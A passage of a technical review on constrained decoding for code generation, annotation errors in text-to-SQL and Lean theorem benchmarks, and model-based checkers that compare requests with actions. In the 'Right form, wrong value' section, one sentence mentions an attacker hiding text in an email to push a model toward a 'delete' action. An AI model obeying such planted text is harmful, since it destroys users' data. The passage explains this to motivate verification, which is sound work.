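A JSON schema can fix the fields of a tool call, list the permitted names and limit numbers to a range. A grammar can enforce the syntax of a whole programming language. But Mündler and colleagues found that syntax caused only 6% of compile errors in generated TypeScript, while failed type checks caused the other 94%.

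One of their examples is a half-written program that contains `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which a grammar accepts, but the resulting program does not compile. Their checker tracks the type of every variable and searches for operations that lead from the type at hand to the type required. Here it finds that a number's `toString` method returns text, so it permits `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`.

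The experiments used six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints cut compile errors by 75% on the HumanEval benchmark and by 56% on the MBPP benchmark. A perfect syntax check would have cut them by 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because most wrong programs compile and type constraints don't fix those. For the smallest model on HumanEval, compile errors fell from 103 to 44, but the pass rate rose only from 29.1% to 30.2%.

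Even that gain depends on how the experiment used the constraint. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the failures with it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checker to every program, and the pass rate usually fell. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Even the share of its programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some runs hit the time or token limit.

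Much of the harm came from valid programs that the checker could not handle. One model began to call isPalindrome, a helper function it would have defined later in the program. TypeScript allows this but the checker does not, so the mask blocked the rest of the name after "is". The model instead wrote isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else, and the resulting program was well typed but wrong. When the smallest model generated code without constraints, 4,231 of its programs compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of those.

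To isolate this effect, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed one harmless option, the space before an equals sign, so that the grammar accepted "foo= 1" but not "foo = 1". The table shows how often the output matched the reference exactly:

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
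|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most and did not help the strongest, which made almost no syntax errors. The incomplete grammar made the strongest model nearly useless, usually because it ran out of time. It seems safer to let a capable model generate freely and apply an incomplete constraint only when the result fails a check, as Mündler and colleagues did.

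Other systems enforce rules about what a program does. *ChopChop* (2025) lets developers program such rules, and at each step it checks whether any possible completion still obeys them. It can require the output to be equivalent to a given program, but somebody must first supply that program. Its outputs satisfied the rules more often than outputs generated with syntax constraints alone. *AGDecode* (2026) targets operations in C whose result is undefined. For example, it permits division by `num` only where earlier code establishes that `num` is not zero. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* describes still stronger type systems, in which a type can require a number to be positive or two matrices to have compatible sizes, and says that nobody knows how well guided decoding will work at scale. A program that obeys all of these rules can still divide by the wrong nonzero number.

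### Do constraints make answers worse?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when answering in a JSON schema than in free text. Dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. In later experiments, researchers have tried to separate the possible effect of asking for a format in the prompt from that of enforcing it with a mask.

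*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions and compared free text with four formats, each requested in one condition and enforced in another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared requesting JSON with enforcing it on 200 school mathematics problems. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) made the same comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turned 200 requests into calendar entries. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only whether the mask was on.

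| Study | Effect of requesting the format | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | −3.9 points on average | −1.6 points on average |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | small or positive | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points on three models |
| Ray | not measured for this task | −43.5 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | not isolated | no loss, and gains of up to 17.4% |

Differences between models explain only part of the conflict, because results also vary for Qwen3-8B, which appears in the first two studies. On competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points and enforcing it lowered the score by another 6.5. On the easier school problems, requesting the format had almost no effect and enforcing it lowered the score by 1.2 points. A single figure for how much structured output reduces accuracy would therefore be misleading.

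Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if it permits that answer. Let P(Y*) be the original probability of the correct answer Y*, and let Z* be the product of the Z<sub>t</sub> along its tokens. With a mask that permits Y*, the model writes it with probability P(Y*)/Z*, which is at least P(Y*) because Z* is at most 1. In the email example, the mask raised the chance of a correct step from 0.15 to 0.75 if archiving was right, but cut it from 0.80 to zero if asking was right, because it blocked asking.

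The proof also assumes that the model's prior reasoning stays fixed and that the correct answer can be written in only one way. Answers often have several correct forms, and a mask that blocks the model's usual form can lower their total probability. This happened with the space before the equals sign. The same effect also explains the fall with Mixtral, because most of the strings ending in 1 that it would have written without the mask did not fit the grammar.

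Something similar probably explains Ray's result, the most alarming of the four. Every calendar entry the model wrote without the mask already satisfied the schema. A mask that permitted all those entries would have left them unchanged, if the prompts and other settings were the same. So either the mask was stricter than the schema check, for example by requiring the fields in a fixed order, or something else differed between the two conditions. The drop is real for that set-up, but it is weak evidence that masking itself makes models choose worse values.

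The gains that Nguyen and colleagues measured come mostly from masks that give the decoder information about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask required exactly four letters. With the same reasoning beforehand, the mask raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%. Masks also help when a model would otherwise produce malformed output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested models that do not write strictly from left to right. Without a mask, random sampling cut one model's accuracy on function calls from 63.9% to 22.3%. Adding the mask recovered most of the loss.

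Most of these studies support letting the model reason freely before the constraint begins. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* has the model write an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. On school mathematics problems under a strict JSON format, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in a similar way. They also found little or no loss in most recent commercial models when they requested a format only in the prompt, so the loss from requesting a format may disappear as models improve. However, a schema that leaves out the right answer will reduce even a strong model's accuracy.

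### Right form, wrong value

Ray's calendar test measures how many wrong entries a schema check misses. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes. A calendar would have accepted the entry. The model produced 17 wrong entries without the mask and 104 with it, and all of them satisfied the schema, so a schema check would have caught none.

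A tighter schema that permitted only 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes would have prevented the model from writing 180, but it could still have written 60. Similarly, a schema can restrict a file operation to files that exist, but the model can still pick the wrong file. An attacker can exploit this by hiding text in an email that makes the model more likely to choose "delete", since the mask permits "delete" regardless of why the model chose it.

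Developers could also build a separate schema for each request, so that "a 30-minute meeting" allows only 30 as the duration. The constraint would then guarantee the right value, provided that the person or program that wrote the schema had interpreted the request correctly.

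## Expert audits of the reference answers

A schema written for one request guarantees the right value only if its author understood the request. Most published error rates compare a model's output with a human-written reference answer, so they similarly depend on that answer being right. A solver can expose a wrong reference answer when a model's query disagrees with it, as SpotIt did on BIRD, but experts have to read the reference answers to find out how many are wrong.

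### An audit of two query benchmarks

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development set. They also audited the 121 examples with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a variant of Spider 2.0. The audit had three stages:

1. SAR-Agent, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, examined each example. It ran its own queries on the database, for up to 30 rounds, and reported whether the reference answer was right and whether the question was ambiguous.
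2. Two of the paper's authors independently checked every example that the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, all four authors discussed the case until they reached a consensus.
3. The authors looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty examples that a team at Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

An example counted as wrong if it had at least one of four kinds of error, and some examples had several.

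| Kind of error | Case from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The query doesn't match the question | The query includes boundary values that the question excludes | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | The query looks up who edited a post, not who owns it | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | A racing driver who finishes a lap behind counts as not finishing | 28 | 9 |
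| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Any of these | | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

Some of the errors are large. One BIRD question asks what percentage of cards without a power value are in French. The reference query joins the cards to a table with one row per translation, so it divides by the number of rows instead of the number of cards. It returns 13%, but the correct figure is 48% (14,892 of 31,053 cards).

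Another question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. BIRD gives models background information with many questions, and for this one it equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12". The reference query therefore sorts the schools by the column "Enrollment (K-12)", which includes kindergarten pupils, and returns the top one. In an invented example, one school has 300 pupils, including 60 in kindergarten, and another has 280, including 10. The reference query would pick the first school, although it has 240 pupils in grades 1 through 12 and the second has 270. A model that correctly left out kindergarten would lose the point, and one that repeated the mistake would gain it. If the same school came first with or without kindergarten, the test would not reveal the mistake.

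### Ambiguity and possible inflation

Ambiguous questions make up 16% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 15% of the Spider examples. Some of these examples also contain another kind of error, so subtracting them all from the error totals gives only the minimum number of examples with an error other than ambiguity. For BIRD, subtracting the 78 ambiguous examples gives a minimum of 185, or 37% of the benchmark. Jin and Zhu recorded the other three kinds of error 257 times, so at most 257 examples (52%) have one. The same reasoning gives a range of 48% to 63% for Spider.

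The procedure could also have inflated the count. The people who judged the flagged examples had built the agent that flagged them, and they read its arguments before deciding. But they rejected 46 of its 274 flags on BIRD and 9 of its 79 on Spider. The third stage could only add errors, but its effect was small. Without it, the rates would have been 46% and 58%.

The procedure also lowers the count because nobody systematically reread the examples that the agent had passed, and the agent had missed 23 of Arcwise's 161 errors.

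The choice of standard probably matters more. Arcwise's audit of the same BIRD questions implies an error rate of only 32%. Jin and Zhu count an example as wrong if BIRD's background information is wrong, even when the query follows that information correctly. This happened with K-12, and with patients whose age BIRD computes by subtracting one year from another. Such a query matches the text the model receives but not what the user would want. A third is a cautious estimate of the error rate for BIRD Mini-Dev, and a half is defensible under Jin and Zhu's stricter standard.

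### Scores and ranks after correction

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from the full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the background information in 17. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. The average score rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, but individual systems moved in different directions:

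| System | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (joint 1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 52% (16th) |

The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the ranks exaggerate the change, because seven systems scored between 68% and 70% after correction, so one or two questions could move a system several places. GSR, for example, fell nine places even though its score rose by two points.

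CHESS's gain of 19 points is harder to dismiss. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's verdict from wrong to right, and in 11 of them CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. Clearer questions do not explain the general rise either, because correcting only the reference queries, with the questions and background information unchanged, gave an average score of 70.4%, almost the same as with every correction.

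The corrections may still favour some models. Jin and Zhu revised examples in up to three rounds to reach agreement with SAR-Agent, which runs on an OpenAI model. The ten systems that also used an OpenAI model to write queries gained 11 points on average, while the other six gained 3. This could mean that OpenAI's models interpret the questions in similar ways. But four of the other six systems use models fine-tuned for database queries, which may have lost points because they had learned the habits of BIRD's annotators.

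### Specifications for verified programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. In vericoding, a model receives a specification and writes a program and a machine-checked proof that the program satisfies it. The researchers inspected by hand five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. In roughly a quarter of these successes, then, the proof was valid but the task was not the one the benchmark's builders intended.

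This sample contains only successes, so it overstates the problem if weak specifications are easier to satisfy. It also mixes human and machine error, because a language model translated many of the specifications from one language to another, though some of the weak ones came from human-written sources. CLEVER is better evidence about human error, since Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of its 161 human-written references.

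### Statements of mathematical theorems

Mathematicians face the same problem when they state theorems in Lean, because a valid proof does not show that the formal statement matches the original theorem.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the formal and informal versions of 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition mathematics. The versions differed in more than half of the problems, and 16 formal statements were impossible to prove. One of these was meant to state that the product of (1 + 1/2<sup>k</sup>), for k from 1 to n, is always below 5/2. Its author left out the parentheses around each term, so Lean applied the product to the 1 alone and added the fraction afterwards.

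Errors of this kind lower a prover's score, but other errors raise it. In 45 of the test problems, the formal version was far easier than the original. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, solved 37 of these before correction and 27 after. It also solved 5 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, once they were corrected.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. Many warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero gives 0. A formula that looks right in ordinary notation can therefore mean something else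 in Lean for certain inputs.

The clearest evidence that careful experts miss errors comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand, and a team with expertise in both mathematics and Lean reviewed each one. They then asked two AI models to look for errors and checked the findings themselves. They confirmed mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%) that the human reviewers had missed, even though the team had rated 36 of the 50 theorems as the easiest kind to state.

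In 7 other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed. Most of these gaps are trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the bound is zero. Expert readers would supply the missing condition without noticing, but a faithful Lean translation would be unprovable.

*Formal Conjectures* is a large collection of research problems in Lean. Human reviewers with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026) still reports 291 corrected mistranslations, and Browning and colleagues counted 511 corrections by October 2026. In at least 83% of the 291 cases, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translating it. AI tools helped with most of the recent contributions, so people did not make all of these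 mistakes.

Review and repair do not reliably solve the problem. BIRD's developers had two annotators work on each question independently before an expert reviewed the result. Spider's developers rewrote the questions of 71 of the 121 public examples in July 2025, but Jin and Zhu found that this lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six examples. The developers updated the reference queries after the audit. A single human-written answer is therefore weak ground truth, because the person who wrote it may have misunderstood the request or written the answer down incorrectly.

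### How wrong labels distort measured error rates

The labels used to measure a checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate often come from reference answers. The invented checker from earlier sorts 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In this example, suppose that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, independently of the checker's own mistakes.

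The group labelled "wrong" now contains 95 wrong actions and 45 right ones. The checker passes 19 of the wrong actions and about 43 of the right ones, so its measured miss rate is 62 out of 140, or 44%, more than double the true rate. The increase is this large because wrong actions are rare, so a few mislabelled right ones make up a large part of the group. The measured false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%.

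BIRD's corrected questions give a rough idea of the effect in practice. For the average system, the corrections changed 16.4 verdicts from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. In rounded numbers:

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Originally labelled right | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Originally labelled wrong | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

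If the corrected verdicts are true, a checker that always agrees with them makes no mistakes. Measured against the original labels, however, it would appear to miss 16 of 38 wrong queries (42%) and reject 8 of 62 right ones (13%). A checker that reproduces the original labels would appear to make no mistakes, but it would actually miss 8 of 30 wrong queries (27%) and reject 16 of 70 right ones (23%). An evaluation based on the original labels would therefore rank the second checker above the first.

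These figures are approximate because the systems wrote new queries for the corrected questions, which changed some verdicts. But the second checker is plausible. A model could share the annotators' mistakes if it was trained on queries they wrote, or if it takes "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12.

Rereading the cases where a checker and a label disagree would uncover all the wrong labels if the checker were perfect. But a checker that had learned the annotators' mistakes would agree with the wrong labels, so evaluators also need to reread a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

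## Experiments with models that compare a request with an action

A new request has no reference answer, so a checker has only the request and the action. Language models can compare the two because they can process both English and code. Researchers have tried giving a model the request and the action together, giving it the request and a back-translation of the action into English, and training a small verifier on labelled examples.

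### Direct judges and back-translation

A *direct judge* reads the request and the formal action in one prompt and decides whether they match. Approval checkers for tool calls mostly work this way too. The prompt can be a single question or a procedure. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of textbook theorems that AI agents had written in Lean, uses a procedure. The judge first answers whether the Lean statement implies the textbook statement, and then whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. The Lean statement gets the top score if both answers are yes. If only the first answer is yes, the Lean statement is stronger than the textbook one.

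A model that directly judges whether an action matches a request may be biased by reading the request first, so back-translation hides the request from the model that describes the action. This design goes back to *Clover* (2023), a system for programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program satisfies its contract. A model wrote a new description of each program from the contract alone, and GPT-4 compared it with the original description. According to Amster and colleagues, this check accepted all 60 correct programs, but with a single attempt it caught only 40% to 70% of each kind of error. *FMC* (2025), which used back-translation to filter competition problems in Lean, makes the usual argument that models describe formal statements better than they write them and that comparing two English texts is relatively easy.

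*Clover* did not test a direct judge for comparison, so its results cannot show whether hiding the request helps. Its correct programs were also all unedited originals, while its incorrect ones were altered copies, so a judge could have scored well by detecting only signs of editing.

### A benchmark with harmless rewrites

Amster and colleagues built a benchmark to fix both problems, along with claimcheck, a back-translation tool. The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a formal artifact in one of four languages. The Dafny pairs come from *Clover*'s textbook programs. The others are competition problems stated in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

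| Pairs | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithful, original text | 62 | 293 | 285 | 185 |
| Faithful, harmlessly rewritten | 118 | 338 | 325 | 248 |
| Unfaithful | 182 | 665 | 310 | 223 |
| Total | 362 | 1,296 | 920 | 656 |

Each unfaithful pair is a correct pair with a deliberate error added. For a program that swaps two integers, one variant changes the request to "Assign the second integer to the first integer", another makes the contract apply only when the first integer is 0, and a third makes the contract require that nothing changes. Edits to the mathematical statements negate them, change a number, loosen or tighten an inequality, or replace "every" with "some". All 182 unfaithful Dafny programs still pass Dafny's verifier, so the verifier does not catch these errors.

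Almost a third of all the pairs are harmless rewrites, which change the artifact's text but not its meaning, for example by joining two conditions with "and" or adding a double negation. Dafny proved each Dafny rewrite equivalent to its original, and Lean did the same for the Lean rewrites. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules of logic that hold for any statement. A judge that passed every unedited artifact and rejected every edited one would pass only 825 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, the unedited originals.

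### Back-translating remove_front

The faulty contract for removing the first element of an array, mentioned earlier, is one of the Dafny pairs. The request is to remove the front element of the array a and return the result as c. The contract requires a to have at least one element and states:

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

A Dafny slice includes its first position and excludes its last. For the array [5,7,9], the contract therefore demands [5,7], but the request calls for [7,9]. The correct slice would be `a[1..]`. Claimcheck handles the pair in two steps:

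1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the contract without the request. It writes that c contains the elements of a from index 0 to a.Length − 1, and adds that this means all elements except the last.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the request and this description without the contract. It rejects the pair because the request removes the first element and the description removes the last.

Step 1 needs the added explanation because "from index 0 to a.Length − 1" could also describe the whole array. If the description is vague or wrong, the judge cannot check it against the contract. Showing the judge the contract too seems an obvious safeguard, so Amster and colleagues also tested that version.

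### What back-translation gained and lost

They compared claimcheck with two direct judges that also used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One just answered yes or no. The other also received the list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch that claimcheck's judge gets, to rule out that information as the cause of any remaining difference. The scores are *macro recall*, the average of the share of faithful pairs that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A checker that passed everything would score 50.

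| Checker | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct judge | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct judge with the list | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the artifact | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the direct judge and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the better-informed direct judge. Showing the artifact to claimcheck's judge lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejected more faithful pairs.

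Most of claimcheck's advantage is a lower false-alarm rate, on both originals and rewrites. On Dafny, its miss rate was also lower, at 5.5% compared with 7.7% for the direct judge with the list. On Lean, its miss rate was higher (11.6% compared with 4.1%), but its false-alarm rate was lower (about 13% compared with about 30%). Macro recall on Lean was therefore higher with claimcheck, but someone mainly worried about missing wrong statements would prefer the direct judge with the list.

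Three further experiments changed one part of the method at a time:

- Without the back-translation, the judge scored 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than the version that saw both the artifact and its description. This judge used claimcheck's own answer form and instructions, so those don't explain the gain.
- When the model writing the description could see the request, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 points fewer of the unfaithful pairs. This supports the idea that a request leads a model to describe what it expects to find.
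- Removing some of the benchmark's rewrite rules from the judge's list changed the scores by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not simply giving away the answers.

In an earlier version of the test, claimcheck's input accidentally included labels recording how each pair was made, while the direct judge's input did not. Amster and colleagues discarded those results and reran everything.

### Stronger judges gain less

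The advantage depends heavily on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models, using the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the artifact. The table gives macro recall for the two languages with the most varied errors.

| Judge | Lean: direct | Lean: direct with list | Lean: back-translation | Dafny: direct | Dafny: direct with list | Dafny: back-translation |
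|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. Its direct judgments on Lean were barely better than chance, and back-translation raised its score by 27 points. On all four languages, Gemini's score with back-translation was within a point of its score as a direct judge with the list.

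Changing the judge also helped more than changing the method. Given the list, Gemini scored higher in a single call on every language than the full version of claimcheck did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers with access to a strong judge may therefore have little reason to add a back-translation step. The full version, in which the judge doesn't see the artifact, might still help Gemini a little, since it was the better version with Claude. But Gemini already scores around 95, so it has little room to improve on this benchmark.

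### An experiment where the direct judge won

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite a year earlier. It tested three checkers on Lean statements of problems from China's university entrance exam. Models had written the statements, and people had labelled them as right or wrong. The checks used DeepSeek-V3 throughout.

| Checker | Share of passed statements that were right | Share of right statements passed | F1 |
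|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R). Back-translation scored clearly lower than the direct judge on F1 because it rejected half of the right statements. But it also passed far fewer wrong ones, about 4 for every 100 right statements in the sample, compared with about 37 for the direct judge.

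F1 also overstates how well a lenient judge performs. If 73% of the statements in the sample were correct, a checker that passed every statement would have got the same two percentages as the direct judge.

The winner, LeanScorer, is a more structured direct judge. One model lists the conditions and conclusions of the problem, and another rates how well the Lean code matches each one. LeanScorer rejects the whole statement if there is a single major mismatch. In the example that Yu and colleagues give the judge, every condition matches at least roughly, but the conclusion s < t has become s ≤ t, so the statement fails. *FormalRx* (2026) reproduced LeanScorer with comparable results.

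The choice of score cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because back-translation reduced false alarms and increased misses on claimcheck's Lean pairs but did the reverse in *Mathesis*. The most likely cause seems to be how each study compares the two English texts. Claimcheck's judge has a list of differences to ignore and decides whether both texts express the same guarantee. A judge asked a stricter question may reject a description just because it is worded differently. An accurate back-translation will also mention details that Lean requires but an exam problem leaves implicit, such as the type of each variable.

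A third study, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues built Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java methods into assertions that a computer can test. They first asked models whether the back-translation was equivalent to the original sentence, but the models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing. They then had a model check whether every clause of each text appeared in the other, and averaged eight scores.

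The measure was the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct assertion above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The direct judge scored 0.622, a plain back-translation check 0.610 and the clause-by-clause check 0.659. The direct judge and the clause-by-clause check both had the method's documentation. Without it, the clause-by-clause check fell to 0.618. All the scores are low, and the differences between them are small.

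Monty's final answers are much better than these scores suggest because it also generates five candidate assertions, runs them on test inputs and withholds answers with low scores. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 75.0% of first attempts on the main dataset were right. Monty answered 344 of the 416 tasks, and 91.6% of those answers were right. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy again rose only slightly, from 90.6% to 92.6% on a subset of 96 tasks.

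One of Monty's examples shows that an English description of code can leave out a bug. The original sentence says that if the index is valid, the value there after an insertion is the inserted element. One candidate assertion crashes if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". Its back-translation omits the crash, and the judge gave it a perfect score. Running the assertion on test inputs exposed the problem.

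Model strength doesn't obviously explain the result in *Mathesis*, since weak judges gained the most in claimcheck's tests, though a weak back-translator could have hurt performance. Nobody has varied the models, the comparison question and the kind of error separately on one set of statements, so the dispute remains open. The evidence suggests that a back-translation check needs clear instructions about which differences to ignore.

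### Translating again and asking a solver

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a solver instead of a judge to make the comparison. They tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

1. A model translates the rule into a logical formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
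3. The model translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.
5. If they are not, a diagnosing model reads all four texts and picks the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, repeats the later ones and checks again, up to three times.

The table shows how many rules ended with two equivalent formulas. "Starting over" means translating the original rule afresh after each failure.

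| Rules | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | No repair | Starting over | Diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
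| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly in this set-up because it nearly always located the error in the first translation. The instruction to check the steps in order caused most of this. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of first diagnoses that located the error in the first step fell from 84% to 9% on the traffic rules.

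As with several translations of one request, agreement between the formulas does not show that either is right. Suppose a model translates "remove the front element" into the faulty contract from claimcheck's benchmark. An accurate back-translation will describe an array without its last element, and translating that description accurately will produce the same faulty contract. The solver will then find the two contracts equivalent. Claimcheck catches this error because its judge reads the request. More accurate later translations make the solver more likely to miss an error in the first one.

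Disagreement is still informative, probably because rules that are hard to translate cause errors at every step. The rules that repair did not fix had nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depend on another quantity, or concepts missing from the logical vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues checked the meaning separately with a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. After repair, it classified the back-translation as unrelated to the rule or contradicting it for 15% of the rules that passed the solver and 31% of those that failed.

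A person with training in formal methods then read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. The sample is tiny, but it suggests many failures were false alarms caused by the later translations. In the traffic experiment, about three quarters of Claude's diagnoses located the fault in those later steps, and repairing them leaves the first formula unchanged. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore probably came from removing false alarms rather than correcting formulas.

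### A trained verifier for database queries

Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, trained a small classifier to estimate whether a database query answers a user's question. The classifier receives 67 features instead of the text of the question and query. Most of the features come from GPT-4o's and GPT-5.2's answers to fixed diagnostic questions, such as whether the user's question is ambiguous and whether the grouping fits the request. A parser supplies the ten features that record which SQL operations the query uses. A verdict based on these features is easier to trace than a single score from a language model.

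The training set had 2,000 queries, half of them correct, meaning that they gave the same result as BIRD's reference answer. On 1,521 queries for databases not in the training set, TraceSQL classified 62.5% correctly, with an F1 score of 66.5%. GradeSQL-7B, a language model trained for the same task, classified 57.5% correctly, with an F1 score of 61.9%.

TraceSQL did better than GradeSQL, but neither verifier is good. The results for the 11 databases add up to 872 right queries and 649 wrong ones. TraceSQL passed 41% of the wrong queries and rejected 35% of the right ones. A verifier that passed every query would have been correct 57.3% of the time, almost as often as GradeSQL, and its F1 would have been 72.9%, higher than that of either verifier.

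The three features that mattered most, by one measure, may explain why. They were whether a query removes duplicate rows, limits the number of rows, and computes an aggregate such as a total. Taken alone, each feature describes the query, not whether the question called for that operation. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) connects the question to the query with fixed rules instead of a trained model. If the question contains "unique", for example, the query must remove duplicates or group rows. These rules are predictable, but they check only that an operation is present, so a "top five" query that sorts by the wrong column can still pass.

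TraceSQL also accepted only 60.2% of BIRD's own reference queries. Some of those rejections may be justified, because many of the reference queries are wrong. The labels for training and testing came from the same faulty references, so the true error rates could be better or worse than the measured ones.

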